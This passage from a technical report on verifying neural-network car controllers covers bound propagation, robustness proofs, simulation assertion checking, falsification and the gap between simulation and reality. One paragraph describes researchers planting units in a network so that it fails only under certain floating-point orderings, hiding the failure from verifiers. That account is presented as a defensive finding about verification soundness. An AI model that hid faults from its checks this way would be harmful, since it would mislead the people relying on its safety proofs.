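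2. **Sensor model.** The analysis converts states into network inputs, here the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed. The problem assumes perfect sensors, so these values follow exactly from the state. With a camera, the developer would need a model of how each state produces an image.
3. **Network bound.** Bound propagation encloses every acceleration the network could request for those inputs.
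4. **Vehicle dynamics.** The equations of motion, which include air drag and a lag in acceleration, carry every state forward by 0.1 seconds under every request that the bound allows.
5. **Next state set.** The tool encloses the result in a new set and starts again. Fifty rounds cover 5 seconds.

The gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. The proofs do not cover harder braking by the car ahead, a third car cutting in, or anything that happens after 5 seconds.

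The enclosures in steps 3 to 5 are usually somewhat too large, and the excess compounds from one round to the next. Suppose a car is up to 1 m from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back. The true offset x becomes x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so after ten steps the car is within 1 mm of the centre. Plain interval arithmetic treats the offset (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.5 to 0.5) as unrelated, so their sum runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the computed range extends about 58 m on either side of the centre, far outside the lane.

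Real tools avoid much, but not all, of this problem by carrying formulas that link the correction to the state. On a spacecraft-docking task, the tool CORA computed a reachable set that, in the words of Sasaki and colleagues, "explodes over time", although simulated runs looked stable. No tool proved the full docking task. Splitting the starting set can help. CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for a small quadrotor drone in 58 minutes by dividing the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the same requirement only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each varying direction.

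The result can also depend on how the analyst models timing. Three tools proved that a network controller brings a pendulum into its permitted range when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and the same controller failed under that assumption. An engineer who uses such a proof for a car must therefore show that the modelled timing matches the timing of the car's computer.

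The set of problems solved in the comparison is almost the same as in 2025, and none of the controllers has more than 1,000 units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The smallest steering network in Ghalan's study has about five times as many units and takes 7,056 inputs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons and describes direct verification of planners with millions as intractable. Training can also affect verification time. On a robot-navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one its developers had trained on sets of states instead of single states.

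### Three ways in which a guarantee is local

Researchers call several different things "local", and a safety case has to keep them apart because each leaves a different gap.

| The proof holds only | Example | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Near a given input | Every image within 8/255 of one photograph | The next photograph |
| From a given set of starting states | Own speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s | A car that starts at 25 m/s |
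| For a limited time | The first 5 seconds of braking | The sixth second |

The limits are independent. The cruise-control proof covers every network input that can arise, however far apart the inputs are, but only for those 5 seconds and from a limited set of starting states. A proof about a photograph involves neither time nor a vehicle. A developer could in principle remove the time limit and still have a proof that covers only a tiny set of starting states.

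More proofs of the same kind do not necessarily cover every image the controller will receive. Proofs around 10,000 recorded images give no guarantee for an image outside all 10,000 neighbourhoods, and a car's camera constantly produces such images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers usually care about all the relevant neighbourhoods, not a single one. Nobody has a precise list of these neighbourhoods for a public road.

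### Why pixel changes describe fog badly

Most proofs about images use a ball around a reference image x₀, meaning all images in which each colour value is within some ε of the corresponding value in x₀. The ball is convenient because it limits each input to a simple interval. It suits camera noise fairly well, since noise changes each pixel slightly and more or less independently. It works less well for fog, which changes many pixels a lot and in a correlated way.

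In the usual haze formula, a pixel of brightness J becomes tJ + (1 − t)A, where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, asphalt has a brightness of 80, a lane marking 180 and the fog 200. If half the light gets through, the asphalt becomes 140 and the marking becomes 190. The asphalt has changed by 60 levels, so any ball around the clear picture that contains the foggy one must have ε of at least 60/255, more than seven times the 8/255 in the example above.

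The ball would also contain pictures that fog could never produce, such as ones where the marking fades to 120, the asphalt around it brightens to 120, and a false stripe at 140 appears beside it. A network that steers the same way on every picture in the ball has to ignore faint stripes, but in real fog it needs to follow them. The developer therefore learns little about fog if the proof fails, and if it succeeds, the network may be ignoring the road.

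Even tiny physical changes are awkward to express in this form. MetaRoom, a set of competition queries about indoor robots, bounds the effect of moving a camera with a separate interval for each pixel. The movements include shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, but a camera on a moving car shakes far more than the cameras in these queries move.

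A better description uses the physical cause as the input. In the haze formula, all foggy versions of one scene depend on the single number t, so a proof over a range of t covers only images the formula can produce. Where no formula exists, researchers use a generative network, which produces images from a few numbers. One competition example connects a generative network to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about it. Because the proofs cover generated images, the developer still has to show that the generator covers what a real camera would see. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned their haze formula for a similar reason.

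### Why "drives safely" has no direct formula over images

The set Y is as hard to define as X. In the cruise-control problem, "safe" is an inequality between distance and speed, which are both variables in the model, but an image contains no variable for distance. A formula for "if a pedestrian is on the road, brake" would have to define which pixel patterns show a pedestrian on the road, and nobody can write that definition.

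Verifiers therefore usually prove a substitute called local robustness. For a classifier, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines this as every image within ε of x₀ receiving the same class as x₀. For a steering network, it means that the angle changes by no more than some δ. Neither version requires the output for x₀ to be right. If the network steers towards a ditch for x₀, a robustness proof guarantees that it will steer within δ of that angle for every image within ε of x₀.

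Sometimes the output should change. In an image 84 pixels wide, a distant child may occupy only a few pixels. If ε is large enough to erase the child, the ball around an image of an empty road includes an image of that road with a child on it, and a proof that the car's response stays the same would show that the car does not respond to the child. Robustness supports a safety case only when there is separate evidence that the reference output is right and that every image in the ball calls for roughly the same action.

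### Attempts to go beyond local guarantees

The time limit is the easiest to remove, at least for systems with few variables. The usual method is to find an invariant, a set of safe states that the vehicle cannot leave. To prove that it cannot leave, it is enough to show that the controller keeps the vehicle in the set for one step from every state in it, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

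*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives an invariant for adaptive cruise control. With gap p, relative speed v and maximum relative braking B, the car must always satisfy p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², so that full braking can still prevent a collision. Suppose B is 5 m/s², the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s, and the network decides every 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 12 m, the network may keep the car's speed constant, because the gap will be 11 m at the next decision and 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 is still more than 10² = 100. At 10.5 m, holding that speed would break the invariant, because the gap would shrink to 9.5 m and 2 × 5 × 9.5 is only 95. Since the requirement is a formula in gap and relative speed, a verifier can check the network against it for every pair of values that satisfies the invariant.

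*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same kind of logic to a highway car with a neural controller. It proves that the modelled car stays free of collisions on trips of any length, even when reaction time and braking force vary. The model has a single lane, with cars ahead or behind, so it leaves out lane changes. The work also exposed inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator supplied with the case study. The researchers tried to fix them and found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the training environment. The attempted proof therefore also tested the simulator, which is how the corroborative method is meant to work.

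Other proofs cover an entire bounded state space. In the cersyve queries from VNN-COMP, a second network marks the states it classifies as safe. The verifier must show that, within fixed bounds, every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. The control tasks have between two and six state variables, and the network under test already includes the vehicle's equations of motion and the controller.

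A related set of 80 queries concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The verifier must show that a quantity called a Lyapunov function falls at every step, which forces the drone towards its target. Two tools settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle ReLU units more easily than sines and cosines. The proofs therefore hold for this network, and someone must bound its error before they apply to the drone.

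All these results depend on a short list of state variables and a model of how they change. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a certificate that nearby trajectories move closer together, and notes that exact verification of such certificates is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. Developers of an end-to-end driving network have no comparable list, because the state of the world includes every other road user.

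Other work removes the reference input by trying to prove global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce similar outputs. The verifier must then reason about two runs of the network at once, which takes much more computation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses a version that applies only where the network is confident. According to the paper, tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for this global version managed tens at most. The paper reports a method that outperforms those earlier global tools. Even a complete proof would show only that the network behaves consistently, and consistent behavior can still be dangerous.

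### The proof and the program in the car

A proof normally treats a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision. The car's computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or if a 32-bit program subtracts the two large numbers first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order may depend on the hardware, the software library or the number of images in a batch.

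Szász and colleagues turned this effect into an attack by inserting units that compute sums of this kind into a network that recognises handwritten digits. Depending on how a sum came out, the network's accuracy was either its normal 98.11% or 0.11%. One altered network failed when a graphics processor received images singly but worked when the same processor received them in batches of ten. The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All ten missed the failure that depended on precision and the best hidden of the failures that depended on order. The verifiers had bounded the ideal function correctly, but the deployed program computed a different one.

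The attack required someone to plant the units, so it does not show that ordinary driving networks fail this way by accident. Rounding usually shifts an ordinary network's output very little, and a proof with a comfortable margin may well still hold. The developer would still have to bound the rounding error to know that the margin is large enough. The result matters more for a carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

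Szász and colleagues explain what a practically sound verifier would probably need, though they do not offer one. If the car's computer always performs the same operations in the same order and precision, bound propagation can follow those exact steps and include the rounding. Another possible approach is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. In both cases the proof applies to one combination of network, software and chip, so the developer would have to check it again after changing any of them.

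Verifiers are programs and have bugs like any other. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample on the main track. One early-stage tool produced 955 of these errors, partly because of a late bug, while α,β-CROWN produced one. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A safety case could then rely on a small checker instead of the whole verifier.

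## Checking driving rules in simulation, and whether the results hold on a real road

Simulation can test an end-to-end driving network without a mathematical description of every possible camera image. A tester builds a scene, lets the network drive through it, records the positions of all road users and checks the recording against an assertion. The distance to a pedestrian, for example, can be read from the simulator's log. However, each run covers only one case, and the images, the traffic and the car's movements come from models that may be wrong.

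### From the Highway Code to an executable check

Under Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, drivers joining a road should wait for a gap big enough to do so "safely". *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn such a sentence into software. An engineer picks out one clause, rephrases it as a question that an outside observer could answer, writes the question as a logical condition, called an assertion, and checks by hand that the assertion still matches the text. One rule can easily need five to ten assertions. Some clauses cannot become assertions because they concern what drivers should assume or decide, which an observer cannot see.

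A check of Rule 170 could test whether the nearest approaching vehicle is far enough away when the car enters the main road. Harper and colleagues store the position and outline of every road user at each time step in a geographical database, along with the shape of each lane. A query can find the first time step when the car's outline overlaps the main road and measure the distance to the nearest vehicle approaching in the lane the car is entering.

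It is harder to say how far is far enough. Schwammberger and colleagues translate the spatial part of the rule as follows:

safe gap ≡ free ∧ length ≥ size of the car

This means that a stretch of road is free and at least as long as the car. They plan to add timing in a later step. Without it, a five-metre space between two lorries travelling at 60 mph would count as safe. To complete the assertion, an engineer has to settle several matters that the Highway Code leaves to the driver:

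- how quickly the joining car accelerates
- whether the approaching driver may have to brake
- how much room must remain once both vehicles travel at the same speed
- what to assume about vehicles that a bend or a parked van may hide

Suppose the engineer decides that the approaching driver should not have to brake. The approaching vehicle keeps a constant speed v, and the joining car accelerates from rest at a rate a, so it reaches v after v/a seconds. In that time the joining car covers v²/2a and the approaching vehicle covers v²/a, so the gap shrinks by v²/2a. If a stopping distance S(v) must remain at the end, the assertion is:

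gap when the car enters the lane ≥ v²/2a + S(v)

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the formula that Harper and colleagues fitted to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances gives about 22 m. With a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s², the required gap is 45 + 22 = 67 m. With 3 m/s², it is 30 + 22 = 52 m. A car that joins in front of a vehicle 60 m away therefore breaks the rule under one assumption and obeys it under the other. (The calculation ignores the time the car spends turning.)

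Harper and colleagues found the same sensitivity in simulated overtaking. In three runs, a car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. The researchers checked each run against the distance required for a relaxed, medium or aggressive overtaking style.

| What happened | Distance to the oncoming car at the start | Relaxed | Medium | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
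| Safe pass | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Miss by less than 1 m | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Head-on collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The simulated car drove in roughly the medium style, so the verdicts in that column are correct. A tester who assumed an aggressive style would have accepted the near miss, and one who assumed a relaxed style would have rejected a safe manoeuvre. Testers often cannot look up the style, since developers may not give them access to the car's internal plans. An end-to-end network that outputs only the next steering and speed commands has no explicit plan to look up.

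### Four types of assertion

The gap assertion applies only at the moment the car enters the lane. Harper and colleagues call such a moment the assertion's reference point, and they sort assertions into four types by when their conditions must hold. The examples below apply these types to joining a road, and their figures are illustrative.

| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
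| Invariant | At every time step | The car never touches another road user |
| Execution condition | At the reference point | The gap is at least as long as required |
| Pre-condition | Before the reference point | The car has been indicating for the last 3 seconds |
| Post-condition | After the reference point | No approaching vehicle brakes harder than 2 m/s² in the next 5 seconds |

The post-condition offers another way to define "safely", based on the manoeuvre's outcome rather than the execution condition's prediction from the gap. However, this check depends on simulated drivers braking as real ones would.

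An assertion also needs a trigger and a setting. A check for smooth braking will fail whenever the car ought to accelerate, and a motorway rule does not apply on a side street. Harper and colleagues therefore give each assertion conditions that specify where it applies, which links the assertion to the operational design domain.

The same queries can run in a real car, but the positions then have to come from sensors, whereas a simulator provides them exactly. Harper and colleagues tried this on video of a human driver overtaking, using a neural network to detect the other vehicles. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a bend, and three of the four checks changed from pass to fail. In the light rain, the verdict then changed back to "pass" for a few frames, although the danger remained.

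### A score for each run

A pass or fail verdict does not distinguish a car that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres from one that stays 30 m away. Temporal logic can also provide a number. In metric temporal logic, the requirement that a distance always stay above d is G(dist > d), where G means "at every moment". Its score is the smallest distance during the run minus d:

ρ = min dist(t) − d

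If the car is 9, 6, 4 and then 7 m from a pedestrian and d is 2.5 m, the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the requirement holds with 1.5 m to spare. A negative score means the run broke the requirement. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two scores, and when they are joined by "or", it is the higher. The 60 m gap in the joining example scores 60 − 67 = −7 with gentle acceleration and 60 − 52 = 8 with brisk acceleration.

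When a requirement combines scores in different units, the choice of units can change which score is lowest. Suppose a run keeps 2 m more distance than required and stays 3 mph below the speed limit. The distance margin is the lower number, but converting the speed margin to metres per second makes it 1.3, which is lower still. An engineer therefore has to scale the parts of a combined requirement deliberately.

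Broad performance scores can also hide poor performance on a specific behaviour. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested learned driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on families of scenes in which some variants require the car to stop. The agent BridgeDrive ranked fourth on CARLA's standard driving score, with 71.8, but its decisions about whether to stop were the least accurate of the agents tested (0.26). The two results differ because the standard score does not distinguish stopping from driving on. An assertion avoids this averaging because it checks only one requirement.

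### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for simulated situations in which an assertion fails. A program picks values for variables such as the speed and distance of an approaching car, runs the simulation, computes the score, and uses the scores so far to choose the next situation. For example, if the first three runs score 12, 9 and 3, the program tries situations close to the third. If these score 1.2 and then −0.4, it has found a failure, because the score is negative. If each run had returned only pass or fail, the first three would all have passed, and the program would have had no basis for searching near the third.

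*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared 32 works on such testing. Many used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the lowest-scoring situations and vary or recombine them. Others used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores and tries situations where the model predicts a likely failure.

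Falsification doesn't require any knowledge of what happens inside the driving system, because the program only sets up the scene and reads the resulting trajectory. A bound-propagation tool has to account for every unit in the network and every possible input in a set, but a simulated run only needs the network to compute its normal output for each frame. Falsification therefore works on both an end-to-end network with billions of parameters and 300 lines of hand-written code, although each run of the larger system takes more computing time.

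A search that finds no failures does not rule out failures in the cases it did not try. If a fault occupies one ten-thousandth of the search space, 1,300 random tests will miss it about 88% of the time. Scores help only if they fall gradually as the search approaches the fault. They give no warning if a network drives well at every fog density except within one narrow band. The search also cannot find a failure that depends on something the tester never varied, such as a pedestrian's clothing.

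Testers also cannot run every possible test. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation of 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of example scenarios. A million simulators, each running one test per second, would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to complete them. A method for reducing the number still left 120 million tests. Steimle and colleagues caution that such figures depend on many assumptions, but more realistic parameters would still leave a very large number of tests.

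### The GoMentum track tests

In 2020 Fremont and colleagues reported physical track tests of failures found in simulation. They chose one scenario, in which an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. They randomly varied the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and length of hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its side.

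The simulator contained a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the requirement. This percentage is not an estimate of risk on the road, because the researchers chose the ranges and made every value in them equally likely. They sampled at random and used the scores to sort the results rather than to steer the search. The results showed no simple relation between the three values and the failures. A few tests chosen by hand could easily have missed the failures.

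The researchers selected seven tests for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed and had only safe tests around them. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, drove the turn while a pulley system pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete about 25 runs.

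| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
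| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed, 14 were safe (93.3%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 91% and 68 to 99.8% respectively, and they are still too narrow as estimates for the whole scenario because the 23 runs repeat only seven tests. The simulation results did help predict the track results. If the two had been unrelated and the runs independent, at least five of the six unsafe runs would have been among the eight runs of failed tests by chance less than 1% of the time.

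The simulation was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one run of the third marginal test, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. That test had a higher simulated score (3.35) than the first "safe" test (2.95), but the researchers had classed it as marginal because tests with similar settings had failed. Those failures were a better warning than the test's own score, though one run is weak evidence for a general rule.

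The score was also an imperfect measure of danger. In the run with the collision, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.06 m of each other, but in another run they came within 1.58 m without a collision. Because the car is much longer than it is wide, the same distance between centres leaves more room when the pedestrian is beside the car than when they are in front of it. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure the distance between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian in future work.

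Part of the mismatch arose because the dummy's platform on the track could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone triggered it when a countdown ended. To reduce this effect, the researchers took four runs with accurate position logs, fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator and ran each case five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in position or timing. The simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds), while repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4.

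A small enough bound on this distance would let an engineer transfer a guarantee from simulation to the track. For example, if a simulated car always stays at least 6 m from the pedestrian, and the real car's distance from the pedestrian differs by at most 2 m, the real car stays at least 4 m away. Deviations of 5 to 11 m would use up the margin of every test in the table, so Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support such guarantees.

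Replaying the logs pointed to likely causes for the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four its planner alternated between yielding and going first. Engineers could sort the failures this way because Apollo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. The study describes neural networks only for detecting obstacles, so it did not test a neural controller.

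### Why rendered images widen the gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a model or simulator and how it behaves physically. A planner that receives distances and speeds is affected only if the simulator gets those quantities wrong. For a network that steers from camera images, every rendered detail is part of the input, including asphalt texture and camera noise. Developers cannot tell by eye which of these details matter, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their fog formula.

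In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured the effect with a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system was an end-to-end network they trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images. The other was modular, with a conventional planner and a lidar sensor to detect obstacles. Each system drove in reality, in full simulation and in mixed reality, where the real car received real sensor data with simulated objects added. On the original track, the systems also drove the real car with entirely simulated sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or off the track.

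| System and course | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

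Full simulation was wrong about the end-to-end network in both rows, and in opposite directions. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call a simulated failure that does not occur in reality a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but missing a real failure creates false confidence and can put an unsafe car on the road. Since the same network and simulator produced both errors, a developer could not correct for them by making every simulated result more pessimistic.

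On the difficult course, the real car failed all five runs when given simulated images, just as the fully simulated car had. With real images and virtual obstacles, it succeeded in all five. The simulated images were therefore the main cause of the failures. The simulator's model of the car also had errors, such as left turns 45% tighter than the real car's, but replacing the model with the real car did not prevent the failures.

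The gap also affected the modular system, but the researchers could trace the cause more directly. When they bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The difference between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The end-to-end network has no separate perception module to bypass.

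The experiment used a model car in two rooms, with three to eight runs per condition, so we can infer little about full-size vehicles from the failure rates. It still shows that a simulator can get both verdicts wrong for a camera network, even when its builders have copied the track's layout and used photographs of its floor as textures.

### Measuring a simulator's credibility

Simulation tests must be repeatable. If the same test gives different results each time, the scores used in a search are unreliable and engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran six scripted scenarios 1,000 times each in CARLA. They wanted positions to vary by no more than 1 cm, but the largest deviation was 59 cm, in a scenario where a car hit a pedestrian. Deviations stayed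 below 1 cm when they kept the computer's load to 75% or less and discarded everything after a collision. One car began to deviate about five seconds after a collision that it was not involved in.

Rare deviations are easy to overlook. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a set of 100 runs would include no such deviation about 74% of the time.

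Five years later the problem remains. *Beyond Infraction Scores* notes that outcomes in CARLA vary even when the random seed for traffic is fixed, so a single run is only one sample. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which is mainly about testing web software, cites a study that found a third of CARLA driving scenarios potentially unstable. A tester who finds a score of −0.1 should therefore repeat the run and report how often it fails.

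Driving software, as well as the simulator, can make results vary between repeated runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 identically configured runs whose results differed even without simulated sensor noise. One cause was that parts of the simulation environment ran asynchronously, so variations in computing time affected the outcome. The other was the motion controller's solver, which did not always return the same answer. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator and attributed the variation in their results to Apollo or its interface. If the driving software also varies in the car, testers should measure that variation, because forcing every simulated run to be identical would hide it.

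A simulator can be repeatable and still make the same error every time, so one partial check is to run the test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes using several together, since studies have found that the same driver-assistance system can pass a test in one simulator and fail it in another. Agreement is useful evidence if the simulators have different weaknesses, but much weaker evidence if they share one, such as rendering road surfaces too cleanly. Discarding every failure that appears in only one simulator could also mean missing a real one.

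Sensor fidelity is how closely simulated images or lidar points match real ones. Researchers often compare pixels, textures or statistical features, and the model-car study used 12 such measures for its camera alone. But a closer match may not produce more accurate verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% were attempts to reduce it, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring several of these does not show which discrepancy changes a verdict. A more relevant check for a neural controller is to give it real and simulated images of the same scene and compare its steering. The next step is to compare complete drives, because small steering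 differences can accumulate.

Recordings of real drives allow such a comparison on public roads. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end driving policy, such as junctions, bends and stops. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight more. The simulated values of measures such as average distance from the lane's centre and distance to the nearest road user correlated strongly with the real values.

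A simulator's results can correlate highly with real driving and still be inaccurate. If a simulator always made the distance to other cars 1 m too large, the correlation would be perfect, but every near miss would look safer than it was. *Sim2Val* addresses this by estimating the average from real drives and using simulated runs to reduce the random error in that estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, unlimited simulated runs could cut the estimate's variance to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value. However, a strong correlation in ordinary driving does not show that the simulator also reproduces crashes, which hardly ever occur in the recordings.

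Other road users are also hard to simulate realistically. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilt 800 real traffic scenarios from 15 junctions in CARLA, using more than 100 hours of recordings from roadside sensors. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so their behaviour is realistic only until the tested car departs from what the original driver did. If the tested car joins the road in front of a recorded vehicle, that vehicle does not brake for it. The post-condition on other drivers' braking would therefore pass in every run, while the invariant against contact might fail in cases where a real driver would have slowed down.

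### Learned simulators and the new ISO standard

CARLA and the simulators in the GoMentum and model-car studies build a scene from explicit three-dimensional objects. Newer methods learn much of the scene from recordings. Some reconstruct a real street so that a virtual camera can move through it, and others use generative networks to produce or alter sensor data. A learned world model predicts what the sensors will record next, given what the car does. These methods could reduce the difference in appearance that misled the camera network in the model-car study. But Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an image remains synthetic even when a network learned its appearance from real measurements.

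World models also create new problems for assertion checking. A generated video contains no list of exact positions unless the model produces one separately, so a second network may have to estimate the distance to a pedestrian. A model trained on ordinary driving has few collisions in its training data and may generate implausible ones, or none. If the developer trains the world model and the controller on the same recordings, the same rare events may be missing from both, and a good result in simulation would then be weak evidence. The measurements from CARLA, GoMentum and the model car cannot show how serious these problems are, because they involve the older type of simulator. A developer who relies on a world model needs new comparisons between its output and physical drives, especially drives that went wrong.

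Until recently, there was no international standard for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for testing automated vehicles. ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, on 7 October 2026. It sets out criteria and procedures for tests where the car's actions affect what happens next and for tests where they do not. At the draft stage, ISO named developers, testing organisations and regulators as the intended users and said its scope could extend to set-ups that combine simulation with physical hardware or a whole vehicle.

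According to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 5 November), the scheme examines the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A qualification can support an application for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires evidence that test environments are credible, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, which contributed to the standard, said it hoped later versions would cover the latest simulation methods.

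The standard does not cover validating individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or assessing the driving system. For a neural controller that steers from images, the largest known errors arise in the sensor model, so the controller's developer has to validate that model separately. The result also holds only for a stated purpose. Steimle and colleagues use the term "sufficiently valid" because no simulation model is valid in every respect. A simulator that reproduces speeds and distances well may be good enough to test whether a planner given correct object positions obeys Rule 170, but not to test a camera network on the same rule in fog.

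## What road trials can show

A road trial avoids the simulator's errors because the camera images, the other drivers and the car's movements are real. Developers can learn different things from each mile depending on whether a person is watching, driving or absent.

### Safety drivers, silent running and driverless service

In a trial with a safety driver, the network drives and a trained person takes over when something looks wrong. Testers can measure how well the car keeps its lane, how hard it brakes and how often the person intervenes, but not the network's own crash rate, because the person prevents most of the crashes. Suppose a driver takes over 200 times in a million miles. The network alone would have crashed four times if 2% of those moments would have ended in a crash, but only once if 0.5% would have. Developers can estimate this percentage by replaying the takeovers in simulation,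 but errors in the simulator can then make the estimate wrong.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the network receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done. This is cheap and safe, and it can run in thousands of customers' cars. It shows how often the network and the driver disagree, but not which of them was right. It cannot show where the network's choices would have led, because they never affect the next camera images. In the earlier fog example, a lasting steering error of 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of its lane. In silent running, the driver keeps the car centred, so the same error appears only as a small, steady disagreement.

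Ghalan and colleagues dealt with this problem during training. They let each network drive the route and, when it strayed from it, used the pure-pursuit controller to compute the right correction at that spot. They retrained the network with these corrections and repeated the process until it stayed in its lane.

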